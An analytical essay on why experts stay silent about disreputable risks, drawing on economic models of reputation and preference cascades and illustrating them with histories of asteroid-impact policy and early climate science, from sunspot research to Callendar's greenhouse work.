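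Loury compares this silence to Gresham's law, the economic rule that people spend bad money and hoard good money, so that only the bad stays in circulation. Moderates who do not want to look like zealots likewise keep their opinions to themselves, which makes public debate more polarised than opinion really is. An official might then hear from people who are sure of a catastrophe and people who find the idea ridiculous, but not from the larger number who would put the chance at 5%.

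Loury gives the example of the American campaign in the 1980s for trade sanctions against South Africa. The apartheid government was the most visible proponent of the argument that sanctions would hurt black South Africans. Helen Suzman, who had spent a lifetime fighting apartheid, also thought that sanctions would do more harm than good, but American activists did not take her seriously. Loury thinks listeners have reason to ask what type of person would say such a thing, because they need some defence against manipulation. But the activists already had decades of evidence about Suzman's character.

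Experts can also keep quiet because they want to look competent. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2002) studies an expert whose motives nobody doubts but whose ability is uncertain. An evaluator judges how well informed the expert was by comparing their report with what later happens. This usually doesn't reward honesty, because the expert knows that the truth probably lies between their own finding and the common view, and can look better informed by moving their report towards that view. Evaluators expect this and stop taking reports at face value. At best the expert can convey the direction of their evidence, for example that a risk is higher than people think, but not its strength. This is a serious loss for an official, who might do nothing about a 1% risk but a great deal about a 20% one.

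Experts can keep quiet to look unbiased or to look competent, but only the first motive involves reputational contamination. An adviser who wants to look unbiased avoids a warning because zealots give it too, and would avoid it even if sure of being proved right. An expert who wants to look competent gains if a surprising claim proves correct, but avoids making such claims and would be just as quiet about an improbable risk that had no disreputable supporters. Long delays before the truth emerges are also worse for the expert who wants to look competent. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that such an expert can convey nothing unless the evaluator later learns something about the truth.

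In both models the experts cannot prove what they know. Orzach (2025), in *Self-Censorship of Hard Information*, instead considers advisers who have evidence that anyone can check, which they can hide but not invent. He finds that they may still hide it if ideologues are more likely than honest advisers to have looked for it. Suppose that half of all advisers are honest, and that 20% of the honest ones and 60% of the ideologues have the relevant data. If everyone published what they had, the probability that an adviser was honest would fall from 50% to 25% once they published. Advisers who cared enough about their reputation would therefore hide the data, even if honest advisers, ideologues and the official would all want the same decision after seeing it.

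Hiding unwelcome results is a real problem in a disreputable subject, where enthusiasts often do most of the research. Orzach's remedy is for researchers to commit, before they know their results, to publishing them. Some economics journals already accept papers based on the research plan alone. The problem also disappears if honest researchers are more likely than others to collect the data, because then hiding it looks suspicious.

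### What researchers say about their own silence

These models show that honest experts can have reasons to stay silent, but not how many do. The best evidence on that comes from surveys, and Orzach cites two from a 2023 review. In one, nearly two-thirds of psychology professors said that researchers could not mention some well-supported conclusions without being punished. In the other, a national survey of US academics, 91% said they were at least somewhat likely to censor themselves in publications. That figure includes people who were only somewhat likely to do so, and some respondents may have been thinking of little more than tactful wording.

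In *The Chilling Effect*, the sociologist Joanna Kempner (2008) surveyed scientists whose research had come under political attack. In 2003, critics in Congress and a conservative lobby group condemned a list of grants from the US National Institutes of Health as a waste of taxpayers' money. Many of the grants were for research on sexual behaviour and drug use. The institutes defended every grant and withdrew none. Even so, about half of the 82 scientists who responded said they now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications, and about a quarter had dropped entire topics. Four had moved to more secure jobs. About a tenth, however, said the controversy had made them more determined to finish and publicise the work.

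Morris calls changing the words in an application the innocuous kind of political correctness, because readers can usually work out what the applicant means. Dropping a topic is more serious, because nobody learns what the research would have found. Kempner had no comparison group of scientists the critics had not attacked, and researchers sometimes drop topics for other reasons, so the quarter of her respondents who dropped topics is probably an upper limit on the share who did so because of the attack.

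The pressure in Kempner's study came from politicians, but with unidentified aerial phenomena (the US government's term for UFOs until late 2022) it comes largely from other academics. *Faculty perceptions of unidentified aerial phenomena* (Yingling, Yingling and Bell, 2023) surveyed 1,460 academics at 144 American research universities. About 4% had done related research, but 36% had some interest in doing so, and 43% said they would be more likely to take it up if a reputable scholar in their discipline did so first.

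The survey cannot show how many American academics would study the phenomena if there were no stigma. Only about 4% of those invited replied, and people who found the subject interesting were presumably more likely to do so. Academics also avoid subjects that nobody will fund, whether or not they are embarrassing. But lack of money does not easily explain why academics would want someone respectable to go first.

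### How silence can turn into a rush to speak

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) explains what can happen when many people are waiting for someone else to go first. He wanted to explain why revolutions surprise everyone and then look inevitable afterwards. In his model, people gain socially by publicly siding with a camp, and gain more the larger the camp is, but they suffer psychologically when they misrepresent their views. So each person has a threshold, the amount of public support a view must have before they will express it themselves.

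Suppose ten experts privately think a risk is serious. Two of them will say so once one other expert has. Of the other eight, one will speak after two others have, the next after three, and so on up to nine. Nobody is willing to go first, so all ten stay silent. Then one of the two boldest retires, no longer cares what colleagues think, and speaks. The other bold expert follows, then the one who was waiting for two people. The rest follow in turn until all ten have spoken, even though only one expert became more willing to speak and nobody's view of the risk changed.

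A small difference can also keep most experts quiet. If the expert who was waiting for two others had been waiting for three, only two of the ten would have spoken. An official would think two were eccentric and eight were unconcerned, although all ten were worried.

Kuran's main evidence is historical. In September 1977 a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but sixteen months later he fled. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. People who hated the regime had good reason to hide it while the opposition looked weak, so discontent alone was not enough to start a revolution. *Now out of Never* applies the same explanation to the collapse of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989.

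Nobody can observe the thresholds beforehand, which is a weakness of this explanation. Experts who are hiding a worry look the same as experts who don't have one, so anyone with a discredited theory can claim to have secret supporters. Anonymous surveys can help tell them apart if people trust the anonymity and the worried don't reply at a higher rate than everyone else.

The model is also a reason not to read too much into a rush of experts voicing the worry. The reward for joining a camp grows with its size, so people may eventually join without sharing its view. The first expert to speak risks a great deal, which suggests sincerity, but later ones may only want to avoid embarrassment. The same caution applies to any sudden wave of warnings, including the AI warnings of September 2026.

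### Cascades of true and false warnings

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how such a rush can spread beyond experts to the public and then to lawmakers. People tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A striking event gets people talking about a danger. Some who know little about it believe in it because others seem to, and some who privately doubt it go along to win approval or avoid blame. All of them add to the talk, which makes the danger easier to call to mind and therefore more plausible to the next person. Kuran and Sunstein call this self-reinforcing process an availability cascade.

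Kuran and Sunstein think that campaigners who set off cascades often do good by overcoming public apathy and forcing a debate about long-ignored problems. But a cascade can start even when the danger is not real. Their examples of costly mistakes include the alarms over Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York state next to a buried chemical dump, and over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples.

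Social pressure can also work against a warning. Kuran and Sunstein note that people who want approval will endorse whatever they take to be the dominant belief, that opposing views may then vanish from public discussion, and that this can happen inside one group without affecting the rest of society. If the dominant belief in a scientific field is that a risk is silly, researchers have a reason to laugh at it in front of colleagues, whatever they think privately. Their laughter convinces others that the field has investigated the risk. This can happen even while the public is scared of the same risk.

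To limit harmful cascades, Kuran and Sunstein propose an accessible public database of scientific information about risks, so that people depend less on what others seem to believe. They also want to insulate civil servants better from public demands for new regulation. This insulation would help against false alarms, but it could also delay action on a real danger if the civil servants' advisers were too embarrassed to mention it.

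## Why did asteroid impacts become a government concern only in the 1990s?

Astronomers found the first asteroid known to cross the Earth's orbit in 1932. In 1941 Fletcher Watson of Harvard warned of what would happen if one a few miles wide hit the Earth. Ralph Baldwin in 1949 and Ernst Öpik in 1957 also described such impacts as enormous but very rare, and later estimates have been broadly similar. Yet the US Congress did not ask for a plan to deal with the danger until 1990. Much of this account comes from *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) by Chapman, an astronomer who took part in many of the events and wanted governments to do more.

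### Did Velikovsky make the subject disreputable?

One possible cause of the delay is Immanuel Velikovsky, a psychoanalyst whose *Worlds in Collision* topped the American bestseller list in 1950. Velikovsky argued from ancient myths that Jupiter had thrown out a comet, which caused the plagues of Egypt as it passed the Earth and later became the planet Venus. Astronomers were appalled. The book's publisher, Macmillan, was also the country's foremost publisher of science textbooks, according to Linda Hall Library's *Immanuel Velikovsky*. After hints of a textbook boycott, Macmillan passed the book to Doubleday. The historian Michael Gordin thinks scientists call a doctrine pseudoscience when they feel it threatens their authority or resources, according to *The Pseudoscience Wars*, Turney's (2012) review of Gordin's book of the same name. This boundary-work gave careful astronomers a reason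 not to talk about collisions.

The dates fit this explanation poorly. Palmer (2012), who is sympathetic to Velikovsky, writes in *Science and Catastrophism, from Velikovsky to the Present Day* that scientists had already come to regard sudden global catastrophes as unscientific in the late nineteenth century, after the leading theory of that kind failed. Watson's warning had led to nothing in the nine years before Velikovsky's book appeared. Öpik published his warning after the book, and in 1973 the Nobel laureate Harold Urey suggested that impacts had caused mass extinctions. Chapman's history never mentions Velikovsky. Morrison, who argued against Velikovsky in *Velikovsky rebutted* (1972), went on to lead NASA's first full study of the danger from asteroids.

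Thin evidence explains the early neglect of asteroid impacts better than Velikovsky's influence does. Scientists did not prove conclusively until 1960 that even Meteor Crater in Arizona came from an impact, and the first major search for near-Earth asteroids began only in 1973, according to The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022). Most astronomers were already ignoring impacts before Velikovsky, though he may well have made some of them more reluctant to discuss the subject.

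### From the dinosaurs to a present danger

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues argued in *Science* that an asteroid about six miles wide had killed the dinosaurs. They had found that a thin layer of clay from the time of the extinction was rich in iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. That summer, apparently independently, an advisory panel suggested that NASA look into the current danger from asteroids and comets.

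NASA held a workshop on asteroid impacts at Snowmass, Colorado, in July 1981. Eugene Shoemaker, the geologist who had settled the origin of Meteor Crater, chaired it. The participants estimated how often objects of different sizes hit the Earth, compared the danger with other natural hazards, and discussed using nuclear explosives to destroy an incoming asteroid. They wrote a 90-page draft report, but NASA never released it.

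Chapman interviewed Shoemaker, several other members and the NASA official in charge, and concluded that the report went unpublished mainly because Shoemaker had taken on too much work and never finished it. Some people later suspected that NASA had held the report back out of fear. One participant, George Wetherill, had worried that talk of nuclear weapons in space would make the Cold War more dangerous. Shoemaker published his estimates of impact rates in 1983, but the full argument for a present danger stayed out of print until Chapman and Morrison summarised it in a popular book in 1989.

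Reputation seems to have mattered more in 1988, when Chapman and Morrison offered a paper on the present danger of impacts to a conference about mass extinctions. The organisers rejected it, partly because they feared that the topic would distort rational discussion of the dinosaurs' extinction. Their worry was about the topic's effect on that discussion, not about the evidence. After an appeal, they allowed a poster but no talk. But organisers do have to keep a conference to its subject, and this one was about the distant past.

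A few years later *Science* declined to send a longer paper by the same two authors out for review, and Chapman says the journal never satisfactorily explained why. *Nature* published it in early 1994. The rejection is weaker evidence of contamination because leading journals turn away many papers without review, Chapman was not a neutral judge of his own paper, and *Nature* had already published a technical article on deflecting asteroids in 1992.

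Researchers called the laughter that met their warnings the "giggle factor". Vice President Dan Quayle experienced it when columnists and comedians made fun of him for telling a meeting of aerospace engineers that he was concerned about impacts. He is said to have been angry with Pete Worden, the Air Force officer on his staff who had arranged the speech. But the press was already mocking Quayle for other reasons, so it is hard to know whether the subject hurt his reputation or the reverse.

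Congress took the first official step in 1990, despite the ridicule surrounding asteroid impacts. That April, the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) published a position paper, *Dealing with the Threat of an Asteroid Striking the Earth*, which called for more effort to find dangerous objects. George Brown, a California congressman with a physics degree, and his aide Terry Dawson took up the idea. In September, the House science committee directed NASA to conduct two studies, one on finding asteroids faster and one on deflecting or destroying them.

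### How impacts compare with ordinary hazards

Morrison led the first study. In 1992 his committee proposed the Spaceguard Survey, a network of six telescopes whose name came from a novel by Arthur C. Clarke. The case for it depended on a calculation that *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993) sets out in detail. The calculation multiplies the estimated deaths from an impact of a given size by how often such impacts happen, which gives an average number of deaths per year.

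For a smaller impact on land, they assumed that everyone in the area of the blast would die. They based that area on the explosion over Tunguska in Siberia, where an asteroid flattened a huge area of forest in 1908. With the world's average population density, the expected number of deaths is

N = 2,000 × Y^(2/3),

where Y is the energy in megatons of TNT. An explosion like Tunguska would kill about 14,000 people on average, though most would hit empty land or sea and kill almost nobody.

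Much larger impacts, above roughly 500,000 megatons, would raise enough dust to block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Reaching that energy takes an asteroid between one and two kilometres wide. Morrison and his co-authors put the deaths at 1.5 billion, over a quarter of the people then alive, mostly from starvation.

| Size of impact | How often | Deaths each time | Average deaths per year |
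| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tunguska | Every few centuries | 14,000 | Tens |
| Just large enough to ruin harvests worldwide | Twice in a million years | 1.5 billion | 3,000 |
| The dinosaurs' extinction | Once in 100 million years | 5 billion | 50 |

The middle row accounts for most of the risk. An average of 3,000 deaths a year among about 5.5 billion people is a yearly risk of roughly one in 2 million for each person. For the approximately 250 million Americans of the time, that is about 125 deaths a year. By comparison, floods killed an average of 142 Americans a year between 1966 and 1989, tornadoes 80 and hurricanes 27.

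These figures were very uncertain because nobody knew how much dust it would take to cause a worldwide famine. Morrison and colleagues therefore put the lifetime risk of dying in an impact between one in 5,000 and one in 100,000. An average is also an odd way to describe a danger that kills nobody in almost every year. Edward Teller, the physicist known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, told a meeting in 1995 that mathematicians are happy to multiply a huge disaster by a tiny probability, but politicians look mainly at what may happen during their terms of office.

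Even so, the calculation was a good argument for the telescopes. The network would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run for 25 years, and would find about three-quarters of the dangerous objects. That is an average of $12 million a year to reduce a danger with an expected toll of thousands of lives a year. Officials reasonably wary of figures from astronomers who wanted telescopes could check the main inputs, since the impact rates came from counting craters on the Moon. Chapman supported the survey but thought disease, accidents and war deserved more urgent attention.

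### Edward Teller and the weapons laboratories

The second study, on deflecting asteroids, did much more damage to the subject's reputation. John Rather, who organised it for NASA, held the main meeting in January 1992 at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. He invited many former colleagues from the nuclear weapons laboratories but only a few astronomers. Teller dominated the meeting. He had been a leading advocate of the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. The plan had lost much of its purpose when the Cold War ended.

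According to Morrison (2003), who was there, the meeting began with a report by Teller's protégé Lowell Wood. Wood claimed that any asteroid more than four metres wide would get through the atmosphere and explode on impact, and that about one did so each year, killing hundreds of people on average. This was plainly false, since no such deaths were occurring. Stony objects less than about 50 metres wide usually break up harmlessly high in the air.

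The error mattered because the size of the asteroids determined what kind of defence to build. Stopping the four-metre rocks in Wood's figures would require interceptors ready to launch, much like a missile defence, because telescopes can spot rocks that small only shortly before they arrive. On the astronomers' figures, the main threat was kilometre-wide asteroids, which usually pass near the Earth many times before they hit, so the defence needed telescopes that might find them decades ahead. Morrison wondered whether it was a coincidence that Wood's asteroids were about the size of an intercontinental missile.

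Teller suggested that the largest asteroids might require a bomb a million times more powerful than any yet developed, and other speakers discussed using antimatter. Chapman asked the organisers not to list him as an author of the report.

Journalists became more curious because the organisers had kept them out of the meeting. The physicist Robert Park criticised it in *The New York Times*, and *The Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" Much of the coverage suggested that Cold War weapons scientists were looking for a new enemy. Some journalists also suspected the astronomers of wanting money for telescopes.

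Doubts about Wood's claims and suspicion of the laboratories' motives were justified. They became reputational contamination when people extended them to the telescope survey, which relied on separate evidence and required no weapons. NASA seems to have let this happen. In spring 1993 the agency sent Congress brief, watered-down summaries of both studies, printed very few copies of the reports and issued no press releases. It had advertised about $1.5 million for asteroid searches in 1992, but less than $500,000 was left when it awarded the money in 1993.

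Chapman blames this at least partly on the giggle factor and the controversy around Teller. But Wesley Huntress, who ran space science at NASA, thought work on the hazard competed with the basic research he favoured, and many planetary astronomers agreed. Competition for money could easily explain the smaller grants. It explains the small print run less well, because printing is cheap, though an agency that does not want to pay for a survey has little reason to publicise the case for one.

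In *Colliding Worlds*, Felicity Mellor (2007) argues that asteroid research helped to legitimise weapons in space, though she does not say that most of the astronomers wanted such weapons. In her account, they presented asteroids through stories of sudden danger and technological rescue, like those in science fiction, and these stories led them towards military solutions. She argues that they also lent the missile-defence scientists scientific authority by continuing to meet them despite their own misgivings.

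Morrison's account, which predates this criticism, shows that meeting the weapons scientists gave the astronomers a chance to correct them. At a conference in Erice, Sicily, in spring 1993, Teller wanted a statement in favour of testing nuclear explosives on real asteroids. Shoemaker, the Spaceguard astronomers and even Worden opposed him, and the final statement said that many of those present thought building and testing such systems could wait. Morrison also reports that Teller changed his mind about the four-metre objects within months and came to accept the telescope survey.

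Mellor's view still has some merit. In 1996 Chinese officials cited asteroids as a reason to oppose a ban on nuclear tests, and a US Air Force study that year called for a military planetary defence system. Carl Sagan objected that, whatever anyone's motives, a technology that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. But Congress and the Pentagon did not fund the major weapons proposals, and the military's main contribution in the 1990s was telescopes. Spaceflight Now's *Perspective on asteroid threat evolving* reported that by 2002 participants in a NASA workshop thought diverting an asteroid would probably take gentle thrusts over decades instead of explosives.

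### Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 and the first official goal

At the House hearing on the NASA studies in March 1993, Brown admitted that members new to the subject would tend to be sceptical, because no asteroid had ever killed any of their constituents. In the same speech, reprinted in *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown* (Morrison, 1999), he argued that a survey would replace guesswork with advance warning.

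That same month Eugene and Carolyn Shoemaker and David Levy discovered a comet in orbit around Jupiter. By their own account, the Shoemakers had no NASA money that year. In July 1994 the comet's fragments crashed into the planet and left dark spots as large as the Earth, visible through small telescopes. Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 was a nearly perfect focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible event that puts a neglected risk on the political agenda. It made headlines around the world for a week and harmed nobody. Before the impacts had finished, Congress asked NASA for a plan to find the most dangerous objects, and Brown's committee set a target of cataloguing everything over a kilometre wide within ten years.

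The new study still did not produce a funded programme. Shoemaker led it, was again overcommitted, and reported almost a year late. His group estimated that a ten-year survey would cost about $60 million, but when NASA passed the report to Congress in August 1995, the agency recommended against starting the survey because money was tight. By then Republicans had taken control of the House, Dawson had left the committee staff, and the public had lost interest in the comet. Congress held no hearing. In the late 1990s NASA was spending less than $2 million a year on searches, and private donors paid most of the costs of Spacewatch, a leading search programme at the University of Arizona.

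At a House hearing in May 1998, NASA finally adopted the goal of finding 90% of kilometre-sized asteroids within ten years. That summer it set up an observation programme and an office at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to JPL's *Twenty Years of Tracking Near-Earth Objects*. The survey cost NASA about $3 million a year. Morrison (2005), in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids*, notes that people had come to regard the survey as a "no brainer", although they had not when he proposed it.

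If the evidence became adequate in 1983, when Shoemaker published his impact rates, Congress took seven years to request a study and NASA took fifteen to adopt a goal. Reputation probably accounts for some of the delay, mainly through the poster episode of 1988 and NASA's retreat after Los Alamos. But an unfinished report, competition for research money and a change of control in Congress account for at least as much. Morrison, Harris and colleagues (2003), however, wrote in *Dealing with the Impact Hazard* that the concern had reached governments and the public "with surprising speed".

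In Britain, a government task force accepted in 2000 that the danger was real and made 14 recommendations. By the time Morrison wrote, the government had fully carried out only one, which was to open an information centre. Embarrassment is unlikely to explain why it did so little, since the danger had already been officially recognized. British ministers had little to gain from paying for a survey that the Americans were already doing.

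### False alarms and the Torino scale

Astronomers also damaged their own credibility. In 1989 NASA issued an exaggerated press release about an asteroid that had passed the Earth, calling it a near miss. In autumn 1992 Brian Marsden, who ran the international clearing house for asteroid observations at Harvard, announced that Comet Swift-Tuttle might hit the Earth in 2126. *Newsweek* put "Doomsday Science" on its cover. Later calculations ruled out a collision.

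The most damaging case came on 11 March 1998, when Marsden's centre announced that 1997 XF11, an asteroid about a mile wide, would pass very close to the Earth in 2028 and might conceivably hit it. According to EarthSky's *Asteroid tracking center for near earth object studies*, the message was meant for the few astronomers who could make more observations, but it made front pages around the world. Don Yeomans and Paul Chodas at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory did a more thorough calculation and found no danger, and the correction came within a day. Two films about impacts were due out that summer, and Chapman recalls a reporter who kept wrongly suspecting Marsden of inventing the scare to promote one of them.

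The XF11 alarm was a mistake, but even perfect calculations regularly produce apparent false alarms. After a few nights of observation, astronomers know an asteroid's future position only roughly, so the possible positions on a given date form a long, thin region in space. If the Earth lies inside this region, an impact is possible. New observations shrink the region. While the Earth remains inside, it takes up a larger share of the region, so the probability of an impact rises. In most cases, the region eventually shrinks until it no longer includes the Earth, and the probability falls to almost zero.

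If astronomers report a hundred asteroids that each have a 1% chance of hitting the Earth, about 99 will miss. People who count each miss as an error will trust astronomers less and less, even if every estimate was right.

The Torino scale was meant to prevent this. Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had proposed a hazard index at a United Nations conference before the XF11 scare, and astronomers adopted a revised version at a meeting in Turin in 1999. It gives each object a whole number from 0 to 10, based on the probability of an impact and its energy. Zero means the chance is negligible or the object is too small to do damage. A 1 means a routine discovery, and astronomers use 8, 9 and 10 only for collisions that are certain to happen. In 2005 they changed the description of levels 2 to 4 from events "meriting concern" to those "meriting attention by astronomers",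 because almost all such objects turn out to be harmless.

Astronomers also agreed on rules for announcements. After XF11, NASA asked the researchers it funded to check their results with each other before announcing them. The International Astronomical Union offered to have specialists review any predicted impact within 72 hours. Checking first reduces mistakes, but secrecy would also have caused distrust, so centres in California and Italy now publish their lists of possible impacts online and update them as observations arrive.

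The false alarm over XF11 damaged the astronomers' credibility somewhat, but it also helped them get the survey they had wanted since 1992. In May 1998, after the alarm, the House held a hearing at which members of both parties criticised NASA for neglecting the hazard.

### From the 2005 law to asteroid 2024 YR4

In 2005 Congress passed a law named after George Brown, who had died in 1999. It required NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by the end of 2020. These objects could destroy a region but not civilisation, and finding them requires much larger telescopes. NASA told Congress in 2007 that it could not afford a new programme. The B612 Foundation, a private group that campaigns for asteroid defence, reported that telescope experts thought the agency's cost estimates were too high.

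By 2010, nobody in government was treating asteroid impacts as a joke, and Congress had written the goal into law. But that year the National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* concluded that the administration had not requested enough money to meet the goal and Congress had not provided it. In about 2011, NASA reached the older target of finding 90% of kilometre-sized asteroids.

On 15 February 2013, an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. Nobody had seen it coming, and it injured more than a thousand people, mostly with flying glass. NASA's budget for finding asteroids was already growing before the explosion, which is often given credit for what followed. The budget rose from about $4 million in 2009 to about $20 million in 2012, partly because President Obama wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid, and reached $40 million in 2014. In 2016 NASA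 opened a Planetary Defense Coordination Office and, according to *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg, 2022), took on the new responsibility of defending the planet. The US government published its first national strategy for asteroid impacts in 2018 and updated it in 2023, according to the National Space Society.

NASA tested a deflection method in September 2022, thirty years after the Los Alamos workshop. Its DART spacecraft carried no explosives. It crashed into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened that orbit by about half an hour. Neither asteroid threatened the Earth. Some critics still objected that the technology could be used in war, as Open Forum's *Planet wars* did before the impact.

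Asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers discovered in December 2024, tested the warning system. It was large enough to devastate a city, and early calculations gave it a 1.3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 (Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin, 2026, *Enabling planetary defense*). An international network of observatories notifies governments and the United Nations when the chance of an impact passes 1%, and it did so in January 2025. For an asteroid of that size, passing 1% also meant a rating of 3 on the Torino scale. The probability rose to about 3% in February. By mid-March it had fallen to about 0.001%, according to Milligan (2025), in *Why we are so scared of space*. Astronomers had explained beforehand that this was likely. Officials took the warning seriously while it lasted, but Kendal and colleagues think the episode showed the need for international agreements that countries could act on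 at once.

NASA missed the 2020 deadline, and by 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half of the estimated 25,000 near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide. The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile, which released its first images that year, should find many more. NASA asked for about $250 million for planetary defence in 2024, most of it for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed to detect the heat of dark asteroids that ordinary telescopes miss. The telescope had not launched as of 2026.

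## Did a bad reputation slow the early study of climate change?

In the early twentieth century, some scientists thought that changes in the sun altered the climate, and a few thought that carbon dioxide did. The solar theory had such a bad reputation that young researchers avoided it. Most experts dismissed the carbon dioxide theory because they thought physics had already refuted it. Stigma is therefore clearer in the case of solar research, although the carbon dioxide theory is the one governments eventually had to act on.

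### The sun and the weather

The number of dark spots on the sun rises and falls over about 11 years. From the nineteenth century on, researchers looked for the same cycle in rainfall and temperature, and many reported finding it. The most persistent was Charles Greeley Abbot of the Smithsonian Astrophysical Observatory, who spent decades measuring how much sunlight reaches the Earth. Abbot calculated that the sun was nearly 1% brighter in its more active years, and claimed as early as 1913 that temperatures followed the sunspot cycle. He told the public that solar studies would greatly improve weather forecasts.

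Weather forecasts based on sunspots failed. *Changing Sun, Changing Climate?* (2026), an essay by the historian Spencer Weart for the American Institute of Physics, describes a highly credible prediction that Africa would have a dry spell during the sunspot minimum of the early 1930s. The dry spell never came, which embarrassed some of Britain's most respected meteorologists. Hubert Lamb, a leading compiler of old climate records, recalled that even in the 1960s, for a young researcher to entertain any link between sun and weather "was to brand oneself a crank".

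Lamb published this in 1997, so hindsight may have influenced it. But Jack Eddy, who trained as a solar astronomer in Colorado from 1957, remembered a similar attitude. He told Weart (1999), in *Interview with Jack Eddy, April 21, 1999*, that his teachers considered such claims "uniformly wacky".

Weart calls the bad reputation "well-deserved", and statistics support his view. Anyone who compares sunspots with enough weather records will find a match by luck. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false success, 20 independent comparisons give a 64% chance of at least one. Researchers had far more than 20 records, and could also choose the region, the season and the length of the cycle. Predicting new data exposes lucky matches, and every prediction eventually failed. Nobody had a convincing mechanism either. Abbot's variations were at the limit of what his instruments could detect, and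 satellite measurements later showed that the sun's brightness changes by only about 0.1% over a cycle. Given this track record, meteorologists were right to give new sunspot claims very little weight.

The bad reputation did harm when scientists extended it to better evidence. In 1890 Walter Maunder, an astronomer at Greenwich, drew attention to a German colleague's finding that observers had seen hardly any sunspots for decades in the seventeenth century. The claim was mainly about the sun, and anyone could check it in old records, but Maunder's papers were largely forgotten. In 1965 the chemist Hans Suess pointed out that centuries with few sunspots also had bitter winters in Europe and unusually high carbon-14 in tree rings, but most scientists saw this as just another correlation.

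Carbon-14 is a radioactive form of carbon that cosmic rays create in the upper atmosphere. An active sun has a stronger magnetic field, which deflects some of these rays away from Earth. When the sun is quiet, more rays get through, the air contains more carbon-14, and trees absorb it as they grow. Tree rings therefore provide a record of the sun's activity that doesn't depend on how accurately or honestly people observed it.

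Eddy set out to show that Maunder was wrong. He could not lend the subject prestige. His observatory had laid him off in 1973, partly because it disapproved of his well-publicised side project on Native American stone circles. When he asked the university department across the street for a job, its head said it would "wait and see if anybody good gets laid off". He found temporary work writing a history of the Skylab space station for NASA, and used the travel to read seventeenth-century astronomers in good libraries.

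Their drawings of the sun were so careful that Eddy came to trust their reports of no spots. Records of the northern lights, which are more common when the sun is active, agreed with them. Asian sightings of sunspots with the naked eye also agreed, as did, less certainly, descriptions of eclipses. Then a former teacher suggested that Eddy look at carbon-14, which matched too. Eddy called this "the clinching thing". He published in *Science* in 1976 and named the quiet period, from 1645 to 1715, the Maunder Minimum.

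Weart writes that the paper met the usual scepticism. Eddy remembered an excellent reception, with letters from astronomers he revered and an offer of a tenured post at Harvard, though his own observatory was slower to accept the work. Whichever account is right, Eddy had too little standing for it to explain why people listened. He had several independent kinds of evidence that critics could check, and he promoted it tirelessly, at one conference putting a copy of his sunspot graph in every astronomer's mailbox.

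Stigma probably delayed this research by about a decade, from Suess's paper to Eddy's. It is harder to blame stigma for the delay in the 75 years before that, when nobody had the carbon-14 data that made Maunder's claim convincing.

Eddy was most nervous about the link with climate, and later evidence has supported that part least. Scientists accept that the sun has long quiet periods, but the 11-year cycle changes sea temperatures by less than a tenth of a degree Celsius. The Maunder Minimum may have cooled the Earth by a couple of tenths of a degree, and volcanic eruptions explain at least part of the cold that Suess and Eddy attributed to the sun. Solar activity has fallen since 1980 while the Earth has warmed quickly. So the sceptics were too quick to dismiss irregular changes in the sun, but right that sunspots were not the key to the weather.

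### Guy Callendar and the greenhouse theory

Climatology had little prestige, so ambitious physicists had good reasons to work on something else. In 1953 an advisory group described the work of the US Weather Bureau's climatologists as "exclusively a data collection and tabulation business". AIP's *Climate Science as a Profession* (2025) reports one practitioner's complaint that scientists regarded the field as the dullest branch of meteorology, and adds that the false sunspot correlations further lowered the reputation of research on climate change.

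In 1938 Guy Stewart Callendar, an English steam engineer who studied the weather in his spare time, told the Royal Meteorological Society that the Earth was warming, in large part because of carbon dioxide from burning fuel. Sir George Simpson, a leading meteorologist, replied that the rise in both temperature and carbon dioxide was "rather a coincidence" and that a non-expert could not properly appreciate how atmospheric circulation affected the matter. Perkowitz (2021), in *The unconventional scientist who predicted that rising carbon dioxide levels would change*, suggests that Callendar's position as an engineer who worked alone at home may have influenced his critics.

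Callendar's measurements were very good. He calculated his temperature series by hand from 147 weather stations. *On increasing global temperatures* (Hawkins and Jones, 2013) compares it with a modern series that uses more than 200 stations for 1880 and more than 2,000 by 1935. The correlation is 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. Callendar found warming of about 0.06°C per decade and calculated that carbon dioxide should have caused about half of it.

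But Simpson and the other critics also had scientific objections. In 1900 the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström had reported an experiment in which an assistant passed infrared radiation through a tube of carbon dioxide and then removed a third of the gas. The amount of radiation that got through hardly changed. The gas already seemed to block all the radiation it could, so adding more would make no difference. Water vapour, which is far more abundant, also appeared to block the same wavelengths. The oceans hold about fifty times as much carbon as the air, so most scientists expected them to absorb any surplus.

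The argument from the tube was wrong because it treated the atmosphere as a single slab of gas. Heat escapes to space from the thin upper layers. If those layers contain more carbon dioxide, heat escapes from higher up, where the air is colder and radiates less. The Earth then loses less heat than it receives, and warms until the two balance again. Callendar understood that extra carbon dioxide would raise the height at which absorption mattered, but he couldn't prove that the effect was large. He also left out clouds and the heat that rising air carries.

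AIP's *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026) concludes that the scientists who dismissed Callendar "were reasoning well enough". They were also right about his main evidence, because natural causes produced most of the warming before 1940. *The Sky is Rising!* (2011), a commentary on his paper, notes that the human effect probably did not stand out from natural variation until the 1970s.

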